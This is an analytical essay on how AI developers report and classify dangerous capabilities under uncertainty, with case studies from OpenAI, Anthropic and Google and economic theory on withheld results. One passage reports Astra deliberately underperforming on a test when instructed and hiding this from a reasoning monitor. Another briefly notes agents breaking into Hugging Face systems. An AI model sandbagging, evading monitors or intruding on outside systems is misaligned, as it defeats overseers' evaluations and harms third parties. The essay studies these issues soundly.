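Some ranges are too wide for both limits to be informative. METR's interval for Sol with the cheating runs discarded is 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper limit excludes almost nothing. Reporting both limits makes it look as if the test constrained the answer from both sides. It would be clearer to write "Probably more than 13 hours if we discard the cheating runs, with no useful upper limit."

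A developer could also report a wide range to avoid giving a more precise result. If Model B's developer reports "49% to 79%" when it already has a version trained not to refuse, it is choosing not to narrow the range, because running the 200 questions on that version would remove most of the uncertainty about refusals. A range is a fair result only if the developer can't easily narrow it before release, and the report should explain why the developer couldn't.

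## Classifying a model's risk without a decisive figure

Model B's virology score could be anywhere from 49% to 79%, depending on how many of the 60 refused questions it would have answered correctly. The developer's cutoff is 55%, so the developer doesn't know which side the model is on, but it still has to decide which safeguards to switch on at launch. It can make a precautionary classification, which means treating the model as past the threshold because the evidence doesn't rule that out.

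The procedure starts with a threshold defined in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two such thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. A developer can't safely test this directly, so it tests the skills that such help would require and sets a score on each test that any model past the threshold should reach. When a result is ambiguous, the developer assumes the model is more capable, for example by counting refusals as correct answers.

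As with Model B's 55% line, a score below the line is good evidence that a model hasn't reached the threshold, but scores above every line are only weak evidence that it has. Senior staff then weigh the scores together with expert opinion, outside testing and the record of earlier models. If they still can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, the company applies the safeguards for that level.

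A developer may be unable to rule out that a model is past the threshold even when it probably isn't. Suppose the developer gives Model B a 10% chance of being past the threshold before any testing. A model past the threshold would clear the line on the test 95% of the time. A model short of it would still do so 40% of the time, because the test is easier than the real work. The chance that Model B is past the threshold then drops to about 1% if it falls below the line, and rises to 21% if it clears it. At 21%, the developer can't rule the threshold out, although the odds are still nearly four to one against it. Stronger safeguards are still worth having if the harm they would prevent, should the model be past the threshold, is more than about five times their cost.

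An estimated score of "about 54" lets readers compare Model B with other models and check the developer's guess later, but the classification depends only on the range around 54 including 55. A developer can therefore classify a model from quite poor data, since a wide range that includes the threshold leads to the same safeguards as a score far above it.

### ChatGPT agent: High in biology

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

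The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions, the model did no better than its predecessors. It had the best score so far on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, but that was below the median expert's 42%. On a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn in the lab, it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, but not above the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

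The human testers' findings were also mixed. SecureBio picked ten questions that depend on searching the literature and that the earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could do days of research in minutes, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

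OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and several small gains could add up to cross the threshold without a clear jump at any single release. This is a good reason. If each model scores three points higher than the last and the margin of error is seven points, a developer that waits for a clear jump between consecutive releases will never see one, even after five releases have added 15 points.

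Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly confirmed that the company had activated its safeguards without definitive evidence, according to Fortune (2025). The safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

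Nobody has since shown whether the label was right. The randomized trial of novices with mid-2025 models was too small to settle it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cybersecurity

Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) made the logic more explicit when the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. From past incidents, the company had concluded that severe attacks require finding serious vulnerabilities, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched a test to each of these three skills and set what it calls canary thresholds. Clearing all three thresholds was "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

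GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to clear all three tests. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models tied on professional hacking challenges. The third test, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

The last result may have mattered more than its size suggests. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High because it wasn't consistent enough. If its CVE-Bench score was the reason, the threshold is between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. Any classification based on a threshold has this problem when two models score close together on either side of it.

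Outside evidence was weaker. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on three groups of hacking challenges. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not classed as High, did as well or better on all three, though with different agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones. A reader could reasonably put the chance that the model was High at well under one half and still agree with OpenAI's decision to treat it as High.

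### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about the next risk level up, Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but named no test and gave no score.

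OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It had also stopped some training for two weeks, but that was partly a response to an incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so not all of the delay can be attributed to precaution.

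On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It said it had gathered more evidence since August, and this time it described the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. With OpenAI's experts supervising, it then broke into a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

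OpenAI doesn't date these tests individually or identify one that decided the classification. The supervised attacks fit the definition most closely, because the experts could not give the model ideas or steer its research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the browser attack first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

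Even so, the definition requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's commentary gives no score that separates High from Critical. The company changed its wording from "cannot rule out" to "meets" because it judged the evidence strong enough. A more cautious panel could have kept the weaker wording and applied the same safeguards.

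### Staff opinion in place of a test

Anthropic relies on judgement in a different way. For example, it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as past its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones.

The judgement has less test evidence behind it in AI research, where Anthropic had largely run out of tests hard enough to be useful. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of one of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

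Sixteen people who use a model every day may know things about it that no benchmark measures, such as whether it can be trusted with a week-long project. But the sample is small. If all 16 had answered that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, and they were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, by the same calculation that applies to 16 failed attack attempts.

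A larger survey wouldn't fix the main weaknesses. The respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and they probably use it with similar tools, so they could all underestimate it for the same reason. A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how sure they are. Sixteen people could all answer "no" whether they each see a 5% or a 45% chance that the model could do the job. A report that relies on such a survey should print the exact question and the spread of answers, and the survey should ask for probabilities that outsiders can check later.

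The choice of question also matters. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model doesn't cross the threshold for automated AI research and is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". This is a much more confident claim than "cannot rule out", but it is about replacing staff, and a tool can double the pace of research without being able to do anyone's whole job. METR's later estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models measures something closer to the underlying worry.

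Anthropic also judges models by comparing them with other models. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and it assessed Opus 5 partly by reference to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Comparison needs no precise score, and it is a sensible way to save effort if the new model really is weaker. But if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it has carried the mistake over to Opus 5.

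A label such as "very low" can also hide a change in risk. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Without that qualification, the description would not have shown that the risk had risen.

### Do companies explain why strong scores are safe?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' reports mostly failed to support their conclusions. OpenAI had said its models were not yet able to help novices make biological weapons, but were close. However, o3 matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI said scores on the fourth were nearing the maximum. OpenAI never explained why these results meant that o3 could not yet help novices, or what results would have shown that it could. Stein-Perlman made similar complaints about Google DeepMind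 and about Anthropic, which gave "thresholds" for many tests without explaining what most of them meant.

He also doubted the scores themselves. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR had previously got 0.51 with the same version. Google DeepMind's score on its one AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. With errors that large, a low score gives little reason to call a model safe.

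Later in 2025 Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to rely on safeguards, rather than a lack of dangerous biology capabilities, to argue that their strongest models were safe. Within about three months, all four had acknowledged that these models might have such capabilities. He found decent published evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were robust, almost none from Google DeepMind, and dubious claims from xAI. He was more worried about theft, since a company's filters don't prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

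OpenAI's report on Astra is a good test of how far his criticism still holds. As a precaution, OpenAI again treats the model as High in biology, and it now states a threshold for each of the four tests behind that decision.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
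| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

This is an improvement. Readers can see that three of the four results exceed the line, and that the tacit-knowledge result does so only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The model refused 16 of that test's 60 questions.

The table still doesn't show how OpenAI combines the test results. In February, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity only if it cleared every threshold. By that rule, Astra's 45.4% on published protocols would have ruled out a High classification in biology. OpenAI doesn't state the rule it used for biology, though it may have good reasons to be stricter there because the worst outcomes are so severe. It also doesn't specify what would lift the classification, beyond noting that further laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion.

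Stein-Perlman's objection is stronger where OpenAI concludes that Astra has not reached a given risk level. OpenAI found that Astra had not reached Critical in biology because it scored below the threshold on all four tests for that level. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell assemble, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. For the other three tests, OpenAI calls it "difficult" to set any threshold and chose provisional ones with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. For AI research, OpenAI says that Astra's 78% on a debugging test is below the threshold for High, but it doesn't give that threshold in its commentary.

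Another result in the same report weakens any conclusion drawn from a low score. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this result isn't evidence that it held back in the real tests. But a company that can't reliably tell when a model is holding back has less reason to trust a score just below the threshold.

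OpenAI gives evidence about its safeguards, as Stein-Perlman's later point requires. On the most severe biology requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99.8% figure covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI keeps some details of its wider defences private because they could help attackers.

### What the label hides

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best argument for precaution so far. The company imposed its strictest controls 25 days before it was ready to declare the model Critical. If it had waited for a firm conclusion, it would have spent those weeks developing one of the most capable hacking systems in existence with weaker protection. The safety margin in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI serves a similar purpose.

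The harm from a false alarm is harder to see because it falls mostly on people doing legitimate work. Astra refused 2.2% of harmless biology requests in OpenAI's tests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. OpenAI also warned that Astra's cyber safeguards would sometimes interrupt defenders. These harms are small next to a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, but they last as long as the label does. A precautionary label is hard to remove because proving that a model can't help a novice is much harder than failing to rule out that it can.

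When many models have the same risk label, readers cannot use it to tell them apart. OpenAI classed GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent a month earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex was High "like other recent models". OpenAI applied the label to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, and to Astra in September. A reader who saw only the label would think that nothing had changed in biology for 14 months.

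In cybersecurity, a single risk level can cover a wide range of capability. OpenAI classed both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol as High, although GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten at least once. Astra, classed as Critical, solved nine, so most of the progress on this test took place within High. Irregular may have changed the test between evaluations, but the scores are still far more informative than the label the first two models share.

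Repeated High ratings can also lead people to ignore them. If a company rates ten models in a row High and the first eight turn out to be harmless, its customers will have learned to disregard the rating by the time it is accurate.

The developer can classify the model and add safeguards without waiting for a perfect measurement, and still report what it knows about the score. Model B's entry could read: "We treat this model as past the virology threshold. Its score is between 49% and 79%, depending on refusals, and the cutoff is 55%. We will review this classification if a version trained not to refuse scores below 55%."

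## Withheld results and what readers infer from silence

A developer may have a sound score for a model and still have reasons not to publish all the supporting material. The most likely reasons are those Reed and colleagues suggested for the gaps in the 2025 reports: the material could help an attacker, spoil the test or reveal commercially valuable methods.

These are much stronger reasons to withhold the questions, answers and methods than to withhold the score. Nobody can learn virology from a score such as "53% of 200 questions", though it might help a malicious user decide which chatbot to try. Biosecurity specialists use "information hazard" for detail that helps someone cause harm, and "attention hazard" for publicity that draws their attention to the possibility.

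### Who should see what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers. The Forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts. An asterisk marks items that may move to another tier depending on the result.

| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
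|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; field of biology; general methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; techniques used to enhance the model\* |
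| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

Model B's score belongs in the first tier. The Forum wants public reports to give a model's accuracy even on private tests, along with the human baseline and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. The 200 questions belong in the third tier if they are private, but the developer should still publish one example with the hazardous parts blacked out.

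The main exception is a result that reveals an exploitable weakness. The Forum advises keeping such a result private until the developer has fixed the problem, or for a set period such as 12 months. It also advises withholding the name of an especially vulnerable model unless the model is already public, in which case naming it gives outside security experts a chance to help.

Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques (methods for enhancing a model), but there wasn't enough agreement to put these in the first tier. A developer that follows the Forum could therefore lose marks under STREAM, which expects a report to describe elicitation in some detail. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent and the general approach. A statement such as "Forty hours of prompt development, with web search" would help readers judge whether Model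 B's testers made a serious effort, while giving an attacker very little useful information.

The tiers mix security reasons for withholding information with commercial ones, which is a weakness. The Forum's reasons for keeping biology training data private include both misuse and "proprietary concerns". A reader told only that something was withheld can't tell which reason applied, and should be much less sympathetic if it was commercial. The developer could easily state the reason in the report.

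The asterisks create a different problem because withholding a result reveals part of it. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level, which makes sense for security. But suppose everyone knows that Model B's developer publishes its virology scores only when they are below 55%. Readers can then infer from a missing score that the model reached 55% or more, which is roughly what an attacker wanted to know.

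The developer can avoid this by deciding what to withhold before it runs the test. If it never publishes a breakdown of scores by virus, readers can't infer anything about Model B from the lack of one.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises being as open as possible by default. The paper is part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that test AI. The institute accepts withholding datasets with hazardous contents, findings from adversarial testing (such as working jailbreaks), and test questions that could leak into training data. It notes that these considerations typically concern the design of an evaluation, so they rarely justify leaving out an ordinary score.

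The advice is most useful when it suggests what to publish in place of withheld material. An evaluator that can't release a hazardous dataset can explain how it created and validated the questions, and perhaps include synthetic examples. It can send the details of a jailbreak to the developer and to government institutes, and give the public only a general description.

When test questions might leak, the AAIMES Network recommends keeping some of them hidden and comparing the model's scores on the published and hidden questions. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 published questions and 50% on 100 hidden ones of the same difficulty. The gap is almost three standard errors, so the model has probably seen some of the published questions, and the 50% is the better measure of its ability. The hidden part has to be large, because a developer can use the published part to generate similar questions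 for training.

### Letting someone else look

Under STREAM, a developer can withhold hazardous details without losing marks by giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's attestation in the model report. McCaslin and colleagues mark several items in the standard where they expect this to be necessary. They also allow attestations for other items if the developer reasonably believes that publishing the details would be against the public interest.

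They prefer partial redaction where it works. In their model answer to a sample question on modifying a pathogen, they black out the organism, the gene and the protocol. They leave in the type of laboratory, the four things the answer must cover, the approximate length of each deleted passage, and the question's difficulty ranking (54th percentile). A biologist could judge from this whether the test is demanding, but couldn't use it to modify a pathogen.

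The value of an attestation depends on its wording. An independent body that says only "We have seen the withheld material" confirms that the material exists. To confirm the result, it would have to say something like "We have seen the score and agree that it is below 55%." Even then, the developer could have run the test five times and handed over the lowest score. To rule that out, the independent body would have to confirm that it had seen every run, which it could do only with access to the developer's testing records.

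### Why silence could mean the worst

A well-known argument in economics implies that readers who get neither a score nor an attestation should assume the worst.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or state a minimum number of apples on the label, but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

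The argument works for dangerous capabilities too. Suppose models are spread evenly along a scale of danger from 0 to 1. Each developer has measured its own model and wants readers to think it is safe. If readers assume a silent developer's model is average, at 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 does better by publishing. The remaining models then average 0.75, so developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 publish as well. The average of the rest rises to 0.875, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the most dangerous model has no published result.

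Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything.

Neither argument depends on competition between sellers. Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist that will never deal with the same customers again, and found that even this seller tells the whole truth. He wanted to know what a disclosure law would add to a law against lying, and in his model it adds nothing.

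AI developers don't behave like this. The Future of Life Institute found no disclosure in 15 of the 32 cells of its 2025 comparison, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false.

### When there may be no result to hide

Milgrom himself identified one of the doubtful assumptions. In his model, the buyer can verify both each piece of data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", so the buyer can detect when the salesman is hiding something.

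*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops this assumption. Its sellers are company managers who may or may not have private information about their firm, and investors can't tell whether they do. Managers disclose good news and withhold bad news. As *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains, a silent seller may have nothing to disclose, so a seller with bad enough news can pass for one with no news.

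Suppose half of all developers have no result, perhaps because the test was still running at release, and outsiders don't know which half. Let t be the level of danger at which a developer with a result would do equally well by publishing it or by keeping quiet. Developers with results below t publish. The silent group then consists of

- the half of all developers with no result, whose models have an average danger of 1/2
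- a fraction (1 − t)/2 of all developers, who are hiding a result, and whose models have an average danger of (1 + t)/2.

The average danger of the whole silent group is therefore

[1/4 + (1 − t²)/4] / [1/2 + (1 − t)/2] = (2 − t²) / (2(2 − t))

Sensible readers will assign this average to every silent developer. A developer whose danger is exactly t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so the average must equal t. That gives t² − 4t + 2 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is t = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

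Out of 100 developers, 50 have no result, 29 publish theirs, and 21 hide results that average 0.79. Readers assign 0.59 to all 71 silent developers, which is right on average but too harsh on the 50 with no result and too lenient on the 21 hiding one. Unlike in Grossman's box of apples, the readers' estimate settles almost at once. If they start by assigning 0.5 to silence, one round of disclosure raises that to 0.583 and the next to 0.586, which is the final value to three decimal places.

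The value of t depends heavily on the share of developers that lack a result. If that share is u, the same calculation gives t = 1/(1 + √u).

| Developers with no result | Danger readers should assign to silence | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 90% |

A missing result should worry readers more when the test is routine. Four leading companies reported results on virology questions in 2025, so if a fifth company of similar size publishes none, readers have some reason to suspect a bad score. If nobody else has run a test, readers can infer very little from its absence from a report.

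In other industries, this kind of silence has lasted for years. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was withdrawn. They also mention the asbestos industry, which promoted its products as harmless, contrary to its own research. Customers could hardly infer anything from missing studies if they didn't know the studies existed.

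### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Even readers who know that a result exists may be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game. A sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, to check whether the players' choices followed from those beliefs.

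Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the game did not fully unravel. How much each sender withheld was closely related to how that sender expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information. Both their beliefs and their actions were too generous, so carelessness in choosing a response does not fully explain the error.

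Suppose every developer has a result on the danger scale, but half of readers assume a silent developer's model has average danger, 0.5, while the other half correctly infer how dangerous silent developers' models are on average. If developers care about readers' average estimate, all those with results above 0.67 stay silent. Their models have an average danger of 0.83, so the trusting readers underestimate it by a third of the scale. The sceptical readers estimate it correctly, but there are too few of them to force disclosure.

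Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion "in the absence of repeated feedback", and readers of model reports are in a similar position. In a laboratory, the experimenter can reveal the hidden information after every round. If a developer leaves a virology score out of a model report, the score may never be published, so readers may never learn whether they were too trusting. Professional readers such as government evaluators see far more reports and sometimes get private results, so they probably do better than the participants in the game, though the experiment doesn't test that.

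### A list of the tests that were run

In Dye's model, a developer can safely withhold a bad result only because readers can't tell whether it has a result. A verified list of the tests each developer has run would remove that protection.

In the earlier example, half of developers have no result. If an independent body confirmed which half, readers would assign 0.5 to the developers that ran no test, instead of 0.59. An honest developer that ran out of time should therefore want this confirmation. The other developers would be in the position of Grossman's apple seller, and they would all publish if readers were sceptical enough.

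Even an imperfect list helps. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms disclose more as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. On the danger scale, suppose half of developers have a result, and readers have an even chance of learning that a hidden result exists. A developer that wants to minimize the average danger readers assign to it then publishes any result below about 0.70, compared with 0.59 when readers never learn that hidden results exist. The share of all results that stay hidden falls from 41% to 30%.

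A statement that a test was not run gives readers some evidence that the developer isn't hiding a bad score, even without outside verification. Model B's developer could delete the virology row without making a false statement. But if it had a bad score and wrote "We did not run this test", it would be lying, and its own staff and any outside testers involved could expose the lie. Readers should therefore give "not run" more credit than a blank. A vague phrase such as "not reported" deserves no more credit than a blank, because it would be true whether or not the developer ran the test.

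Readers can correct for missing scores without seeing them if they know how many tests the developer ran. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer therefore assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. Suppose Model B's developer runs ten unrelated tests, each giving a danger score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishes only the three lowest scores, which on average will be about 0.09, 0.18 and 0.27. A reader who thinks there were only three tests will estimate the average danger at 0.18. A reader who knows there were ten will assume that the other seven scores are spread evenly between 0.27 and 1, and will arrive at the true average of 0.5.

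A serious objection to a verified list is that it may discourage testing. In the example with no list, a developer that runs a test in private can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Before it knows the score, it can expect readers to assign it an average of 0.41, compared with 0.59 if it runs no test and stays silent, so testing helps its image. If a verified list forces developers to publish every result, a developer that runs the test can expect an average of 0.5, and one that openly declines to run it also gets 0.5. A company interested only in its image would then skip the test to save money.

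In practice, developers also test to inform their own decisions about safeguards, so they wouldn't all stop testing. But the objection shows that readers need a list of the tests a developer of that kind should have run, as well as a list of the tests it did run. If a developer could easily have run one of the missing tests, readers have to count "we chose not to" against that developer.

### How well the theory fits model reports

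Under the theory, readers should interpret two real omissions differently. Meta said that experts had designed chemical and biological tests of Llama 4 but gave no results. If Meta ran those tests, readers know that results exist, as in Grossman's example. OpenAI published nothing on dangerous capabilities for GPT-5.4 Pro, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested the model separately, which is closer to Dye's case. On this reasoning, Meta's omission looks worse, even though Meta disclosed slightly more. But this doesn't justify concluding that Llama 4 was as dangerous as a model could be, because the theory's other assumptions don't hold well either.

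Grossman's argument requires claims that anyone can check without effort or expense, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify, and so is "Model B poses little biological risk." "Model B got 106 of 200 questions right" looks more like the number of oranges, but outsiders can't check it if the questions and the tested version are private. Readers may then disbelieve the score even if the model is truly safe, so the developer gains little by publishing it, and readers can infer less about danger if the developer stays silent. An attestation is useful here because it lets somebody trustworthy inspect the private material and check the result.

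Publishing a result can also do harm. Suppose every developer has a result, but publishing it is as bad for the developer as a rise of 0.1 in perceived danger. Developers whose models are above 0.8 then keep quiet, and readers should estimate a silent developer's model at 0.9. Publishing dangerous-capability results often does more harm when the model is more dangerous, because the details are more useful to an attacker. Silence would then still suggest danger, but it wouldn't be evidence of bad faith. Dye left such harms aside by studying information that would change a firm's share price without changing its future earnings. A bad virology score could well change earnings, since it may lead to expensive safeguards or lost customers.

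The theory also assumes that everyone knows which results count as good news. A developer that sells tools to security companies may want a high score on a hacking test, since defenders can use the same skill to find flaws. If it leaves that score out, the model could have done badly. The same developer has no commercial reason to want a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, so a reader who finds both scores missing shouldn't draw the same conclusion from each.

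## Publishing early and correcting later

Model B's developer will have a measured virology score six weeks after release. At release, it can publish its estimate of about 54 and replace it later, or leave the cell blank until the measured score is ready. In early 2025, OpenAI and Google each released a strong new model to customers and published most of the safety results weeks later.

### Deep research, February 2025

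On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. At first only ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it, for up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), gave scores on general benchmarks but no results from dangerous-capability tests.

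The next day, OpenAI said in an added paragraph that it had evaluated the early o3 and rated it "Medium" risk, and that it would publish a system card when it opened deep research to Plus subscribers. It did both on 25 February, 23 days after the launch.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that the company tested the model before launch and learned from that work how to improve its methods. OpenAI therefore did more human and automated testing of selected risks before widening access. This is a reasonable way to stage a release, since fewer people can misuse a product while testing continues.

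Critics objected to how little OpenAI published in the meantime. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) complained that OpenAI had offered only a risk rating and a promise. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* also criticized the missing card, but acknowledged that OpenAI had answered some questions about its testing.

OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to deploy only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, so readers learned little from "Medium" except that OpenAI thought it could launch. According to the card, this was the first time OpenAI had rated a model Medium in cybersecurity, which the rating alone didn't show. People defending networks might have wanted to know that three weeks earlier. If OpenAI had settled the cybersecurity rating by 3 February, it could have published it in one sentence without waiting for the remaining tests.

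### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 (Promptfoo, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025) and took about three months to publish everything it had promised.

| Date in 2025 | What Google released |
|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, without a model card |
| 16 April | A model card without dangerous-capability results |
| 6 May | A new version of the model |
| 9 May | An updated card with dangerous-capability results |
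| Late June | A longer technical report |

Google considered the March version "experimental" and planned to publish a card later, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google still had not published the card a week later.

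Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) 22 days after it released the model. The card's list of evaluations includes tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but the card gives no results from them. Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and promised a full technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available.

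In its updated card of 9 May, Google gave a more substantial reason for not treating each release as a deadline. It sets an "alert threshold" well below each capability level it considers dangerous. If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the dangerous level. Google was therefore confident from its tests of Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous.

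This reasoning works only if capabilities grow gradually, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the dangerous level than Google would have liked. It reached the alert threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the dangerous level, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The alert threshold served its purpose inside the company, but readers of the April card could not have known that the model had reached it.

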